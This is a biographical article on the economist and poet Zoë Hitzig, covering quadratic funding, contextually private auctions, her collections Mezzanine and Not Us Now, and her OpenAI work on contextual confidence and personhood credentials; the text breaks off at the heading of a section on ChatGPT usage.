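# Zoë Hitzig: economist, poet and AI researcher

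## Education and early economics: public goods and privacy in auctions, to 2023

Zoë Hitzig is an economist and poet who studies privacy, markets and who controls information. Her main contributions to economic theory are quadratic funding, a rule for paying for public goods developed with Vitalik Buterin and Glen Weyl, and contextual privacy, a standard for auctions and similar procedures developed with Andreas Haupt. She has also published two poetry collections, *Mezzanine* and *Not Us Now*. In February 2026 she resigned as a researcher at OpenAI as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She now works at the Anthropic Institute and will join Johns Hopkins University as an assistant professor.

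### Training

Hitzig earned her first degree in mathematics at Harvard, according to the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's profile *Zoë Hitzig*. She also holds an MPhil from Cambridge, in history and philosophy of science according to Stanford Law School's *Zoë Hitzig*. She finished her doctorate in economics at Harvard in 2023, supported by a Microsoft Research PhD Fellowship. Her doctoral work dealt with privacy, transparency and algorithms in markets and communication. She also studies how mechanism design relates to ideal theories of justice, which are philosophers' accounts of what a just society would look like under favourable conditions.

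### Mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested people's choices lead to a chosen outcome. Economists often take the rules of a market as given instead, and ask what people will do under them. Designing rules is difficult because the designer does not know the facts that matter most, such as how much each person would really pay, and people will misstate those facts whenever it helps them.

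A seller has one painting and wants it to go to whoever values it most. Three bidders value it at $10, $7 and $4. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so everyone has reason to bid below their true value, by an amount that depends on guesses about the others. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so no one gains by misstating their value. The $10 bidder pays $7 whether they bid $10 or $8, and would lose the painting if they bid under $7. The $7 bidder could win only by bidding more than $10, and would then pay $10 for something they value at $7. Economists call a rule strategyproof when telling the truth is a best choice whatever the others do.

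### Quadratic funding

Open-source software, unlike a painting with one owner, serves everyone at once, including people who paid nothing towards it. Economists call such things public goods. In *Mechanisms to Fund Open Source*, Thomas describes the basic problem as free riding, in which people do not pay for what they can enjoy anyway. Suppose each extra dollar spent on a program is worth 5 cents to each of its 100 users. Together they gain $5 from that dollar, but whoever gives it gets back only 5 cents, so nobody gives.

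Hitzig took up this problem with Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *Liberal Radicalism*, proposed a matching rule, and the journal *Management Science* published the paper a year later under a calmer title, *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). They adapted the idea from quadratic voting, a scheme in which people buy votes and the cost rises with the square of the number bought. Under their rule a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

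funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Each c is one person's gift. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and squaring that sum gives the project $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100. Donors give $100 in total in both cases, so the extra $9,900 in the first case comes from a matching fund, which a philanthropist or a government has to supply.

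Clancy's *Optimal Kickstarter* illustrates the rule with a crowdfunding site that has a calculator beside every project. One program there stands at $88,209. A new donor can raise that total by $595 with a gift of $1, by $1,333 with a gift of $5 and by $1,888 with a gift of $10. Under the formula, a $1 gift raises the square root of the total from 297 to 298, and 298² is 88,804. A new donor's first dollar adds far more than the tenth, so the number of supporters matters much more than the size of any one gift.

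Calculus shows why the rule uses square roots rather than another formula that favours small donors. Let S be the sum of the square roots, so that funding is S². One more dollar from person i then raises the project's funding by S/√cᵢ dollars. Person i keeps giving until that extra funding is worth exactly $1 to them, which means they value one more dollar of funding at √cᵢ/S. These values sum to 1 across all donors, so giving stops when another dollar of funding is worth one dollar to everybody combined, which is the textbook condition for the right amount of a public good. With 100 equal donors, S/√c is 100. A user who gives a dollar to the program in the earlier example therefore brings it $100, which is worth $5 to that user at 5 cents per dollar, so the user gains more by giving than by free riding.

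Buterin and colleagues claim this optimum only for what they call the "standard model". For their derivation to hold, each donor must decide alone and be counted only once, and the fund must be able to pay whatever amount the formula gives.

Fake identities break it at once. Someone who splits $100 across 100 invented accounts turns a payout of $100 into one of $10,000. In general n accounts multiply the payout by n, because (n × √(c/n))² = nc, and if the same person also runs the project, the match is profit. Collusion needs no invented people. Two project owners who each meant to put $100 into their own work can agree to give $50 to each of the two projects, and each project then receives (√50 + √50)² = $200. Nothing in the formula separates a hundred strangers from one person with a hundred accounts, so whoever runs it needs some outside check that every donor is a distinct human being.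 (Hitzig returned to that need years later, in work on personhood credentials, which prove that their holder is a real person without revealing who.)

Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, tried the rule with money from the Ethereum Foundation, as Andy Matuschak notes. Thomas objects that the versions in use have changed the mechanism in ways that lose its efficiency, and that more ordinary ways of allocating money often beat them. A limited budget alone can cause this kind of inefficiency. If a fund can pay only half of what the formula requires, then by the same calculus, giving stops roughly where another dollar of funding is still worth $2 to the donors combined, and the project is underfunded again.

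### Contextual privacy

In a strategyproof auction such as the second-price auction, bidders reveal their true values, and the auctioneer can use those values after the sale. The painting example does not show this drawback. In *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, Haupt and Hitzig (2021) motivate their work with a lawsuit that Texas and other states brought against Google. In a complaint from January 2022, the states alleged that Google "induced advertisers to bid their true value" in its second-price auctions for advertising space, then used those bids to set a personal minimum price for each buyer in later auctions. On this account, an advertiser who lost with an honest bid of $4 might face a minimum price just under $4 in the next auction, even with no serious rival. To determine the outcome of the first auction, Google needed to know only that the bid was below the price.

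Haupt was then a computer scientist at MIT, where he took his doctorate; he later moved to a fellowship at Stanford. He and Hitzig call a procedure contextually private when the designer learns about each participant only what is needed to determine the outcome. To make this exact they treat a procedure, or protocol, as a tree of questions, each of which rules out some possibilities. Let θᵢ be participant i's private information, θ₋ᵢ everyone else's, and φ the rule that turns all of it into an outcome. Whenever the designer can tell θᵢ from some alternative θᵢ′ at the end, with the others held at θ₋ᵢ, the outcomes must differ:

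φ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≠ φ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ)

So an auction violates a bidder's privacy if the auctioneer learns that the bid was 4 and not 3 when that difference didn't affect who won or what they paid.

Suppose three bidders are willing to bid 10, 7 and 4. In a descending first-price auction, the price starts high and falls until the first bidder ends the sale by accepting 10. The auctioneer learns the winning bid and, about the other two, only that they were lower, which is enough to determine the winner. In a sealed second-price auction, the auctioneer sees all three bids. The auctioneer needs the 7 to set the price, but doesn't need the 4 or the exact value of the highest bid, since a bid of 9 would have won at the same price.

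Sealed envelopes are only one way of running a second-price auction, and one might hope that a cleverer series of questions would cure the leak. Haupt and Hitzig prove that no series of questions to one bidder at a time can do so for every set of bids, once there are at least three bidders and three possible values. Change the bids to 10, 7 and 7. Either of the two lower bidders could fall to 5 without moving the price, because the other would hold it at 7. If both fell, the price would be 5. The auctioneer has to find out whether at least one of them is really at 7, and must start with somebody. Whoever answers gives away a fact that, with the other bid as it was, made no difference. (Ruling out ties does not help. With three or more bidders and nine or more possible values, some violation still occurs.)

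In later drafts they turn this into a general principle. Privacy violations arise when some participants are pivotal together but not individually, meaning that a joint change in their information would alter the outcome but a change in any one person's would not. This happens in a three-person majority vote when everyone agrees, because two voters could change the result but one could not. It also happens in house exchange when two owners each prefer their own house. If only one changed their mind, both would stay put, but if both did, they would gain by swapping. A designer who wants efficient trades that leave nobody worse off therefore has to ask what the owners prefer.

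Stable matching fails the privacy standard for a related reason. A matching of students to schools is stable when no student prefers another school that admitted someone with a weaker claim to a place. Checking this requires information about both one student's scores and another's preferences, and Haupt and Hitzig show that no stable matching rule meets the standard when the designer questions students one at a time. For example, a student with low priority at every school may submit a full ranking when any ranking would have led to the same placement. Serial dictatorship, in which people choose in a fixed order from whatever is left, meets the standard because the designer learns only their choices, which are the outcome.

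The picture improves for auctions if the designer may ask *how many* participants would pay a certain price without finding out which ones. With bids of 10, 7 and 7, the auctioneer asks whether at least two bidders would pay 8, and the answer is no. Would at least two pay 7? Yes, and that fixes the price at 7 without singling out either of the lower bidders. A round of questions at that price then finds the winner. Economists call this kind of price search tâtonnement. Haupt and Hitzig (2022), in *Contextual Privacy*, set out on a conference poster which rules it rescues:

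| Rule | Questions to one person at a time | With anonymous counting |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | Private | Private |
| First-price auction | Private | Private |
| Second-price auction | Not private | Private |
| Double auction with many buyers and sellers (under extra conditions) | Not private | Private |
| Deferred acceptance, the standard procedure for stable matching | Not private | Not private |
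| Top trading cycles, a procedure for swapping houses or school places | Not private | Not private |

Counting works where everything turns on one price. It does less for matching, where the designer has to know who wants what.

Modern cryptography lets participants jointly compute the result of an auction while hiding every bid from the auctioneer, and Haupt and Hitzig grant that such methods could in principle remove the privacy problem completely. They restrict themselves to plain questions partly because cryptography takes computing time and Google's auctions finish in a fraction of a second. They also doubt that people are reassured by protection they cannot understand, and cite a survey in which only 61 per cent of WhatsApp's users believed the company's statement that it encrypts their messages end to end. With plain questions, a bidder need only remember what the auctioneer asked.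 This is a fair argument for the sale of a house or a painting, but a weaker one for online advertising, where software places the bids and no person is there to remember the questions. Haupt and Hitzig do allow for a version in which the designer queries a secured database that records each query.

### From impossibility to design

The first versions of the paper mostly sort rules into those that pass and those that fail, which gives little help to a designer committed to a second-price auction. Over several revisions, Haupt and Hitzig turned to the more practical question of which protocol has the fewest violations when some are unavoidable. They call a protocol maximally contextually private if no other protocol for the same rule removes some of its violations without adding new ones. In a March 2024 talk at the Luohan Academy, *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, Hitzig presented a new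 auction format as a main result. The December 2025 version of the paper extends the format from one item to k identical items, where the k highest bidders each pay the highest losing bid. The American Economic Review's *Forthcoming Articles* lists the paper as accepted.

The new format is the ascending-join auction. In an ordinary ascending auction, all bidders are active from the start. If three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4, the price rises until the lowest bidder drops out at 4, revealing that value unnecessarily, and the sale ends when the next drops out at 7. The winner's value of 10 stays hidden. In an ascending-join auction for one item, only two bidders are active at a time and the rest wait in a queue. If the bidders with values of 10 and 7 go first, the price rises to 7 and one of them leaves. The auctioneer then asks the third bidder only whether they would pay more than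 7. They would not, so the auction ends without anyone revealing more than necessary.

Losing bidders' privacy depends heavily on the order in which the auctioneer questions people. If the $4 bidder goes first, that bidder drops out at $4, just as before. The winner never reveals the most they would have paid, whatever the order, but a loser's valuation stays private only if the auctioneer reaches them after the bidders who determine the outcome. Haupt and Hitzig prove that any other protocol that protects one more bidder must expose another in some case. They also show that, for auctions and the voting rules they study, a designer loses nothing by asking each person only a rising or only a falling series of threshold questions. The designer then chooses each person's opening question and the order in which to ask.

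In *Supplemental Appendix*, Haupt and Hitzig describe a mirror image of the format that favours losers' privacy, the overdescending-join auction. The price falls from the top and continues past the highest value until it reaches the second-highest. With values of 10, 7 and 4 it stops at 7, and the auctioneer never learns how far below 7 the third bidder's value is. A winner who comes late in the queue is also protected, because by then the auctioneer only needs to ask whether they would pay 7. The choice of format therefore depends on whose privacy matters more. Haupt and Hitzig suggest that winners' privacy mattered more in the 2017 American auction of broadcast spectrum, and that losers' privacy may matter more in repeated sales such as Google's. The finished paper therefore features a format that is not the best answer to the complaint it started from.

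Contextual privacy also has the limitation that it records whether a person revealed unnecessary information, but not how much. Haupt and Hitzig give an example in the same appendix, where the outcome depends only on whether a person's value is exactly 100. In one protocol, the designer asks whether the value is 1 and then whether it is 100. In another, the designer asks for the exact number. Both protocols have the same violations, even though the second reveals more. Haupt and Hitzig recommend breaking such ties with a second measure, which compares the total information revealed, and they prove that the ascending-join auction cannot be improved on by that measure either.

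The definition covers only what the designer learns, but bidders may care just as much about what their rivals learn. In *Private From Whom?*, Gao and Tang (2025) show that among protocols without randomness in which the auctioneer deals with each bidder separately, telling bidders less means telling the auctioneer more. A bidder whom the auctioneer first approaches at a price of 7, for instance, can infer that the others have already bid that far. For second-price auctions, they find that the ordinary ascending and ascending-join formats are efficient, in that no alternative reveals less to both sides, but that the sealed-bid format is not.

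## The poetry: Mezzanine and Not Us Now, 2020 to 2024

Hitzig was still a doctoral student when Ecco, an imprint of HarperCollins, published her first poetry collection, *Mezzanine*, in June 2020. She had written most of the poems years earlier. In *Zoe Hitzig on Technology and the Body*, she told Ertekin-Taner (2025) that some of the opening ones date from when she was an undergraduate. Much of the book came together while she was studying at Cambridge in 2016 and 2017. Many of its speakers are objects. The press Changes published her second collection, *Not Us Now*, in June 2024, and several of the speakers in it are algorithms.

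### *Mezzanine*

The first of the book's five sections introduces its speakers, who include a frog-shaped ring in a department store, a levee where a murder took place, a cryptographer and an auctioneer. The other sections deal loosely with nature, politics, money and the body. In *Zoe Hitzig's Playlist for Her Poetry Collection "Mezzanine"* (2020), Hitzig compares writing the monologues to wandering around with a microphone on a pole and waiting for objects to speak. In the Poetry Foundation interview *Moments Like Tiny Razors*, she said her models were Robert Browning's dramatic monologues, Francis Ponge's object poems and Timothy Morton's book *Hyperobjects*. She added that writing as an object let her "write outside of gender".

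The ring in "Object at the Department Store Speaks" begs a shopper to take it home and to slip it into a hand in the dressing room, which sounds like shoplifting. Near the end it says, "We are all stolen. What is possessing." Hitzig ends the question with a full stop, so it can be read as asking what ownership means or as referring to some force that possesses people. By then the sales pitch has become an accusation, and the last line is about who the store's customers were in the last great recession.

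Hitzig based "The Tamping Iron Speaks" on an industrial accident in the mid-1800s, when an iron rod shot through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. He survived but, as Hitzig tells it, became a much worse person. She says in Napkin Poetry Review's *Considering science through poetry* that the case makes her wonder why institutions decide people's fates by something as arbitrary as their brain chemistry. She came across the rod by chance in a display cabinet at a medical library in Boston, where she had gone to see the Pernkopf Atlas, an anatomy book that its Nazi makers based on the bodies of prisoners. The atlas became the subject of other poems in the collection. At first she thought the tamping-iron poem too strange to show anyone. Writing it taught her that a poet need not explain why an object is speaking if the voice is strong enough.

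Four poems are about men whom American courts wrongly sent to death row. Chicago Review of Books' *"Mezzanine" Offers Truth in the Minutiae* identifies them as "The Levee Speaks", "On Styrofoam", "Objectivity as Blanket" and "Pawn Slip". Hitzig built the series around objects used as evidence, and wrote it in response to *The Innocents*, Taryn Simon's photographs of wrongly convicted people. "Pawn Slip" is about Glenn Ford, who spent almost 30 years on death row and died of lung cancer a year after his release.

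"Objectivity as Blanket" responds to the trial of Earl Washington, who was later cleared by DNA from a blanket. Hitzig goes through the police, the prosecutor, the state and the defence counsel in phrases that each begin with "Nor", then ends with the blanket's fabric, its colour and the bed it lay on. The Chicago reviewer thinks the poem finally reaches a fact here that nobody can dispute. The title allows a less comforting reading, because a blanket also covers things. Hitzig has said that criminal justice ruins lives behind a "veneer of objectivity", and the police and lawyers in the poem all had access to the same blanket.

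Hitzig explains the title *Mezzanine* as "the floor between floors", a place found in every shopping mall, office building and concert hall, and compares it to purgatory. She wanted the poems to speak from a world that is losing its old way of life but has not yet left it. *In conversation*, her written exchange with the poet Jacob Bromberg for *The White Review*, adds a financial meaning. Mezzanine debt, she told him, is a loan that the borrower's present assets do not fully secure, so it "floats, precariously, between the present and the future". Writing in June 2020, early in the pandemic, she thought the United States was stuck in much the same position.

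The epigraph comes from *The Death of Nature* (1980), by the historian of science Carolyn Merchant. Merchant argues that the Scientific Revolution taught people to picture the world as a machine, and that this picture gave them licence to dominate nature and oppress women. Hitzig says the book influenced her so deeply that she always feels she is stealing from it. She chose the passage partly to acknowledge that debt and partly to orient readers. She reasons that if a set of metaphors helped cause the damage, a new set might help reverse it.

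Some of the longer poems combine documents with invention. "Division Day" responds to Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities*, a study of nationalism, and to a paper on black holes that Stephen Hawking co-wrote. It opens in the language of a medical report on the weight of newborn babies. "Fragments from the Imagined Epic: The Island of Stone Money" began with a dream about an epic set on Yap, a Micronesian island where people used large stones with a hole in the middle as money. Hitzig did not feel qualified to write the epic, so she wrote pieces of it, shaped like the stones. She cut the poem from twenty parts to four. The last is a villanelle, a form built on repeated lines, in the voice of a stone that people used as money while it lay in the sea.

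Reviewers disagreed about how well this material works as poetry. The Chicago reviewer found the book socially thoughtful "without being preachy or sentimental" and liked the way it leaves questions open. The reviewer in New York Journal of Books' *Mezzanine* admired the monologues and "Division Day", but found other poems cryptic without the endnotes, and said that turning to the notes broke the book's flow. "The Levee Speaks", for instance, draws on court records from the wrongful conviction of Damon Thibodeaux, which a reader learns only at the back. In other places the notes made matters worse. "Triple Witching" describes smoke from forest fires drifting over a lake, and the note explains that the title refers to days when three kinds of financial contract expire at once. The reviewer could see no connection between the two, and was equally puzzled by the command to "Amortize the sun"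 at the end of "Silent Auction". (To amortize a debt is to pay it off in regular instalments.)

Hitzig has doubts about endnotes too. She told Bromberg that poems must stand on their own, but that notes can help readers who feel out of place. As a student she was grateful for the notes to T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but she later came to resent them because they make readers think the poem has one correct meaning. She called her own notes a compromise. The New York reviewer's examples suggest that the notes work better for the legal poems, where they identify a person and a case, than for the financial ones, where they define a term.

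### *Not Us Now*

By May 2021 Hitzig was writing a long poem about the aftermath of "a mysterious apocalyptic event". She told mclennan (2021), in *12 or 20 (second series) questions with Zoë Hitzig*, that it would probably be the backbone of her second book. The manuscript of that book, *Not Us Now*, won the 2023 Changes Book Prize, which drew nearly 1,200 entries. The Nobel laureate Louise Glück judged the prize and selected one winner. The editors named two more, and each of the three poets was awarded $10,000. Glück wrote the foreword to Laura Newbern's *A Night in the Country*, which suggests that she chose Newbern and that Hitzig was one of the additional winners. The poet Srikanth Reddy wrote the foreword to *Not Us Now*.

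The first of the book's three parts contains five monologues by algorithms. Hitzig had noticed how emotional the technical vocabulary of computer science is. In the study of learning algorithms, "regret" is how much better a program could have done if it had known from the start what it knew at the end. In *Why is it the snake's language that we're all using to build the future?*, she asked Newberry why nobody called it "ex-post loss". In "Bounded Regret Algorithm", the speaker learns from its losses which places, drugs and jobs to avoid, and ends up as a plane that occasionally tries a new route but never flies beyond the sky it knows.

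Each of the five is a single stanza. Hitzig told the poet Jesse Nathan in an interview for McSweeney's that the algorithmic voice was too impatient to bear the silence of a stanza break. Formulas appear among the poems, and a glossary at the back explains the terms through internet forum posts and a fictional Zoom lecture.

A greedy algorithm takes whatever looks best at each step, without planning ahead. To make 30 cents from coins of 25, 10 and 1, it takes the 25 first and then needs five 1s, although three 10s would have been enough. In Hitzig's "Greedy Algorithm", the speaker is the algorithm, and it begins by asking whether this is what "you" wanted, again with a full stop in place of a question mark. It has gone each time to "the nearest destination" and has kept its owner in something that may still count as breath. After a short list that includes cliffs and pills, it complains that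 nobody specified "any real alternatives", and in the last line it wants to hand the task back. In The Adroit Journal's *A Review of Zoë Hitzig's Not Us Now* (2024), the poet Jess Yuan finds longing beneath the machine's efficiency. Nathan focuses more on blame and attributes the failure of imagination to the people who designed the algorithm. The complaint about alternatives supports him, since the speaker did exactly what its instructions allowed.

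"Simplex Algorithm" takes its name from a method for finding the best plan under fixed limits. Suppose a plane can carry 10 tonnes, of which at most 6 may be coal, and a planner scores each tonne of coal at 3 points and each tonne of food at 2. On a graph, the possible loads fill a four-sided shape, and the best load lies at one of its corners. The algorithm starts at a corner, such as the empty plane, and moves to a neighbouring corner whenever that raises the score. From there it goes to 6 tonnes of coal, for 18 points, and then to 6 of coal and 4 of food, for 26. Both neighbouring corners score lower, so it stops. George Dantzig invented the method while working for the American military, and Hitzig says it helped to plan the Berlin Airlift, when Western aircraft supplied the blockaded city.

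The poem has one syllable to a line and winds down the page like a snake. Hitzig describes it as a poem about the biblical fall, in which the fall is the airlift. Its speaker cannot tell whether it is "the save curve" or "the dread curve". In the longest review of the book, in *Strange Dawn*, Paul argues that everything depends on what the algorithm maximises, since the same steps can serve profit or power as readily as food deliveries. He also notes the pun in the ending, where a wren "metes the dawn". "Metes" sounds like "meets", but to mete is to measure, or to deal out punishment.

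The long title poem, which fills the second part, begins at a family's Christmas Eve dinner. A flock of swallows starts to hurl itself against the windows, and the story breaks off. The poem then moves to a set of "tablets" that rearrange the words "we are not us now", and then to fragments that survivors of some disaster are trying to piece together. The people in these fragments have algebraic symbols for names, such as x* and y***, and in one fragment p̄ mourns p*. Yuan compares this naming to the way a model reduces citizens and consumers to variables. In a comment on the page for *Not Us Now* at its publisher, Changes, Reddy notes that the variable "o" is also the "O" with which poets have long addressed a muse or a rose.

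Near the end of the sequence the survivors say, "We are the leaving variable." "Leaving variable" is a term from the simplex method. In the example above, when the plane takes on 4 tonnes of food, food is the entering variable because it rises from zero, and unused capacity is the leaving variable because it falls to zero. Paul concludes that humans are not simply disappearing from the poem, and that their limits remain part of the calculation. The mathematics supports his reading, since a leaving variable stays in the equations and can return at a later step, though readers who don't know this will probably take the line only as a farewell.

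The third part contains "Exit Museum", the book's most direct treatment of stored data. Hitzig describes it as a stream of consciousness from one day in 2025 that someone has uploaded, compressed and corrupted. Dashes divide each line into six units of one or two syllables, and some words break in the wrong place, as in "ea-rly". The day is ordinary, with a hangover, a subway ride, a Zoom call and many texts from friends. Hitzig points out that such messages are already stored on servers, and that anyone who controlled all the servers could work out most of what the narrator did that day and much of what she thought. The fragments look like tokens, the pieces of words from which language models build text, but Hitzig says she was not thinking of language models when she wrote the poem.

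She made the case for privacy more directly to Ertekin-Taner a year after the book came out. She said everyone needs a "protected zone of oblivion" that nobody records or searches, because without one people are held to their past and cannot become someone new. Her more practical reason was that nobody knows who will hold power in ten years or what information they will be able to see.

PN Review's *Systems Failure* (2024) treats the two books as a sequence in which *Mezzanine* shows late capitalism beginning to malfunction and *Not Us Now* comes from after the collapse, as though someone had tried to rebuild the present from a kit with damaged and missing parts. Reviews of the second book were largely admiring, although Paul admits that the algebraic names at first seem to risk "inaccessibility, even gimmick". He was unsure how to say them aloud and settled on pronouncing only the letters,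 but he thinks the lyric beauty of the short poems justifies the device. A friend of Hitzig's, a fiction writer, called "Exit Museum" boring because it has no plot. Hitzig answered that it was meant to be slow and perhaps frustrating.

By then Hitzig was also the poetry editor of *The Drift*, a magazine of culture, literature and politics that began in June 2020. The contributor guidelines on the magazine's *About* page rule out "anything written by A.I."

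### Hitzig on poetry and economics

Hitzig has called her various kinds of work "different modes of working through the same set of questions". In the Poetry Foundation interview she said poetry and economic theory both distil some part of reality into concise expression. She also sees them as opposites, because economics flattens experience into abstractions while poetry enlarges it.

Hitzig told Bromberg that reading and writing poems helps her decide which truths are worth pursuing in research, but that in content, "more often the economics seeps into the poetry". She thinks economics has too little room for what artists find out. She told Napkin Poetry Review that economics often enters her poems "through a kind of disgust" at a language of self-interest, scarcity and competition. One example is "Generalized Method of Moments", named after a statistical technique in which a "moment" is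 a quantity such as an average. The poem includes the instruction "Find moments like tiny razors".

In a fuller account she gave Newberry while working at OpenAI, she said that compression interests her in economics, algorithms and poetry alike. By compression she means reducing something human to a code that one person can pass to another. In economics and computing this frightens her, because the people it affects often cannot see what the simplification left out. Her example is how Boston assigns children to public schools, where economists' analysis of the rules drove major changes in policy. Parents who believe the result is unfair can hardly argue with experts who tell them it is optimal. Poets also compress, but they openly invite readers to question the result and disagree with it.

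When Napkin Poetry Review asked how poetry and economics might work together in future, Hitzig said she had no view on those two fields in particular, which were just the ones she had ended up in. She hoped that combining artistic and analytical thinking would make people more willing to question their institutions, since "Nobody really chose them."

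## The Society of Fellows and OpenAI, 2023 to early 2026

After finishing her doctorate in 2023, Hitzig became a Junior Fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows, which supports early-career scholars for three years in research of their choice. For much of that time she also worked as a research scientist at OpenAI, according to her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

It is unclear when Hitzig joined OpenAI. According to press reports of her resignation in February 2026, she had spent two years at the company, which would mean she joined in early 2024. But *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023), dated October 2023, already lists OpenAI among her affiliations. The paper also cites research from November 2023, so she and her coauthors must have revised it after the date on its cover, and may have added the affiliation then. She was certainly at OpenAI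 by August 2024, when she listed a company address on another paper.

### Contextual confidence

Shrey Jain worked at Microsoft and Pamela Mishkin at OpenAI. Their paper with Hitzig begins with face-to-face conversation. Two people who talk in a corridor know roughly who they are dealing with, and each can guess what the other would not want repeated. Writing, printing and the telephone removed some of this information, and people found ways to restore it, such as seals on clay tablets and postmarks on letters. Generative AI removes more of it, because a model can imitate a specific person's voice or a crowd of voters.

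Jain and colleagues define the context of a communication as its who, why, where, when and how, but not its content. People have contextual confidence when they can identify a communication's true context and protect it from use outside that context. A scammer who phones a parent using a clone of their child's voice undermines the parent's ability to identify the context. A company that trains a model on 20-year-old forum posts undermines protection, because it uses the posts in a setting their writers never had in mind.

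The idea builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is kept when information flows by the norms of the setting in which it was shared. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist, so doing so doesn't violate the patient's privacy, but telling the patient's employer would. (Contextual privacy, Haupt and Hitzig's standard for auctions, depends on what the designer needs to know, regardless of what the participants expect.) Jain and colleagues use contextual integrity to judge single acts of communication, and contextual confidence to describe a whole environment in which violations are rare. They also argue that privacy and authenticity belong together, since people can hardly agree on norms for a setting they cannot recognise.

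They sort remedies into containment and mobilization. Containment strategies counter habits the internet has already established, such as passing on pictures with no record of their origin. For example, a photograph can carry a provenance file, in which each device or program that alters it signs an entry. Mobilization strategies set expectations for uses of AI that are still new. Developers can put a hidden watermark in a model's output, for instance, and families can agree on a "relational password", such as a shared memory, to test a suspicious voice on the phone. Relatives may forget the password under stress, but writing it down makes it easier to steal.

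The boundary between the categories is not very firm. The recipient of a deniable message can be confident who sent it but cannot prove it to anyone else. Jain and colleagues treat such messages as containment in their discussion and as mobilization in their summary table.

One of the mobilization strategies is the data cooperative, which pools its members' data, negotiates how others may use it and returns the benefits to the members. Māori speakers could use one to license recordings on their own terms. Indigenous activists had raised concerns when they found that OpenAI's speech tool could translate Māori. The biggest obstacle is working out how much each group's data contributed to a model. One candidate method is the Shapley value, which averages what a group adds over every order in which the groups could join. Suppose a model would earn $6 with data from group A alone, $2 with data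 from group B alone and $10 with both. A adds $6 if it joins first and $8 if it joins second, so its share is $7, and B's is $3. With many groups, the number of combinations becomes enormous, and a developer would in principle have to train a model on each one.

To show what their framework adds, Jain and colleagues imagine a chief executive who trains a model of herself to attend meetings. An adviser who thinks of privacy as secrecy would strip sensitive material from the model, perhaps until it was useless. An adviser concerned only with accuracy would have its answers checked, which would take up the time the executive hoped to save. Jain and colleagues would instead have the company disclose the model in every message, let staff verify that it is the genuine one, test that they understand it and provide a deniable channel for off-the-record talk. This is sensible advice, but many ordinary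 privacy advisers would also recommend disclosure, so the comparison slightly overstates what the framework adds.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that several of their remedies work only when one organisation controls access to a model. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the watermark or the usage policy. The researchers also focus on establishing norms and leave most of the enforcement problem to later work.

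### Personhood credentials

Some of the remedies require people to prove who they are, and Jain and colleagues worried about giving power to a central authority. They criticised Worldcoin, a digital identity project, for leaving much of the decision-making to a small group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a co-founder of the company that led Worldcoin's early development.

Jain and Hitzig returned to identity the next year with 30 other people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holders are real people without revealing who they are. Steven Adler of OpenAI, Hitzig and Jain are the corresponding authors, and the paper lists them among the fifteen people who contributed most to its direction and content. The group feared that AI would make fake accounts cheaper and more convincing, and that websites would respond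 by demanding everyone's legal identity. Quadratic funding needs a similar check on its donors.

A system of such credentials has to meet two requirements. First, each issuer gives a person at most one credential and periodically checks that it has not passed to somebody else. Second, the holder uses a different pseudonym on every site, and nobody can link these pseudonyms through the credential, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

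Adler and colleagues illustrate the idea with Veritalk, a fictional discussion site whose operators want to limit each person to one account but don't want to know anyone's name. Suppose Ana wants to join. She first applies for a credential from an issuer, such as her state's tax office, which checks her tax number and confirms that it has not already issued her a credential. The credential then goes onto her phone.

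When she signs up, Veritalk asks for proof that she is a person. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, it shows that the phone holds a valid credential that nobody has yet used at Veritalk. In a typical design, the phone produces her pseudonym by combining a secret number in the credential with the name of the site. The same combination always gives the same pseudonym, so Veritalk will notice if she tries to open a second account. A dating site would receive a different pseudonym, and neither site could work out the secret number from its pseudonym. The tax office does not learn that she has joined either site.

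If Veritalk bans Ana, she can't come back with the same credential, but she could use one from another issuer. Adler and colleagues deliberately accept this so that people have a choice of issuer and no single institution decides who counts as a person online. If five organisations issue credentials, one person can have at most five accounts, far too few for a large network of fake ones.

The credential shows that a person signed up, but not that the same person is writing. Ana could let an AI system run her account, or sell access to it. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear on sites that don't limit how often someone can use a credential. Their goal is to reduce the scale of deception, so that a romance scammer has one profile instead of a thousand.

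They also discuss several risks. About 850 million people have no official identity document and could not easily enrol with an issuer that asks for one. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could give them to people who don't exist. A malicious site might ask users to photograph their passports, pretending that this is needed to renew their credentials. Sites could also go on tracking people through their browsers, as many do now, because the credential does not prevent it.

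The system may also be hard to keep voluntary. Discussing AI assistants, Adler and colleagues cite an economic result called unravelling. If verification is available and honest people have reason to use it, anyone who does not verify begins to look dishonest. They welcome this effect for AI assistants because it would expose those with no accountable owner. But it applies to people too, and they concede that others may discount what unverified people say. A dissident who stays unverified because they trust none of the available issuers would then be hard to tell from a bot.

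OpenAI's part in the work also invites suspicion, because the company sells the kind of technology that makes the credentials necessary and its chief executive has a stake in one possible remedy. Adler and colleagues disclose Altman's role in both companies and thank an employee of the identity company for his help, but say they do not endorse its system. They disagree among themselves about whether credentials should rest on government documents, biometric scans or people vouching for each other. They recommend starting with existing documents, such as digital driving licences.

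### How people use ChatGPT

Hitzig's next large collaboration at OpenAI used the company's own records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) studied what people ask the chatbot and how its use had changed since its launch in November 2022. The seven authors appear in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show what Hitzig contributed. All except David Deming, a Harvard economist, were affiliated with OpenAI.

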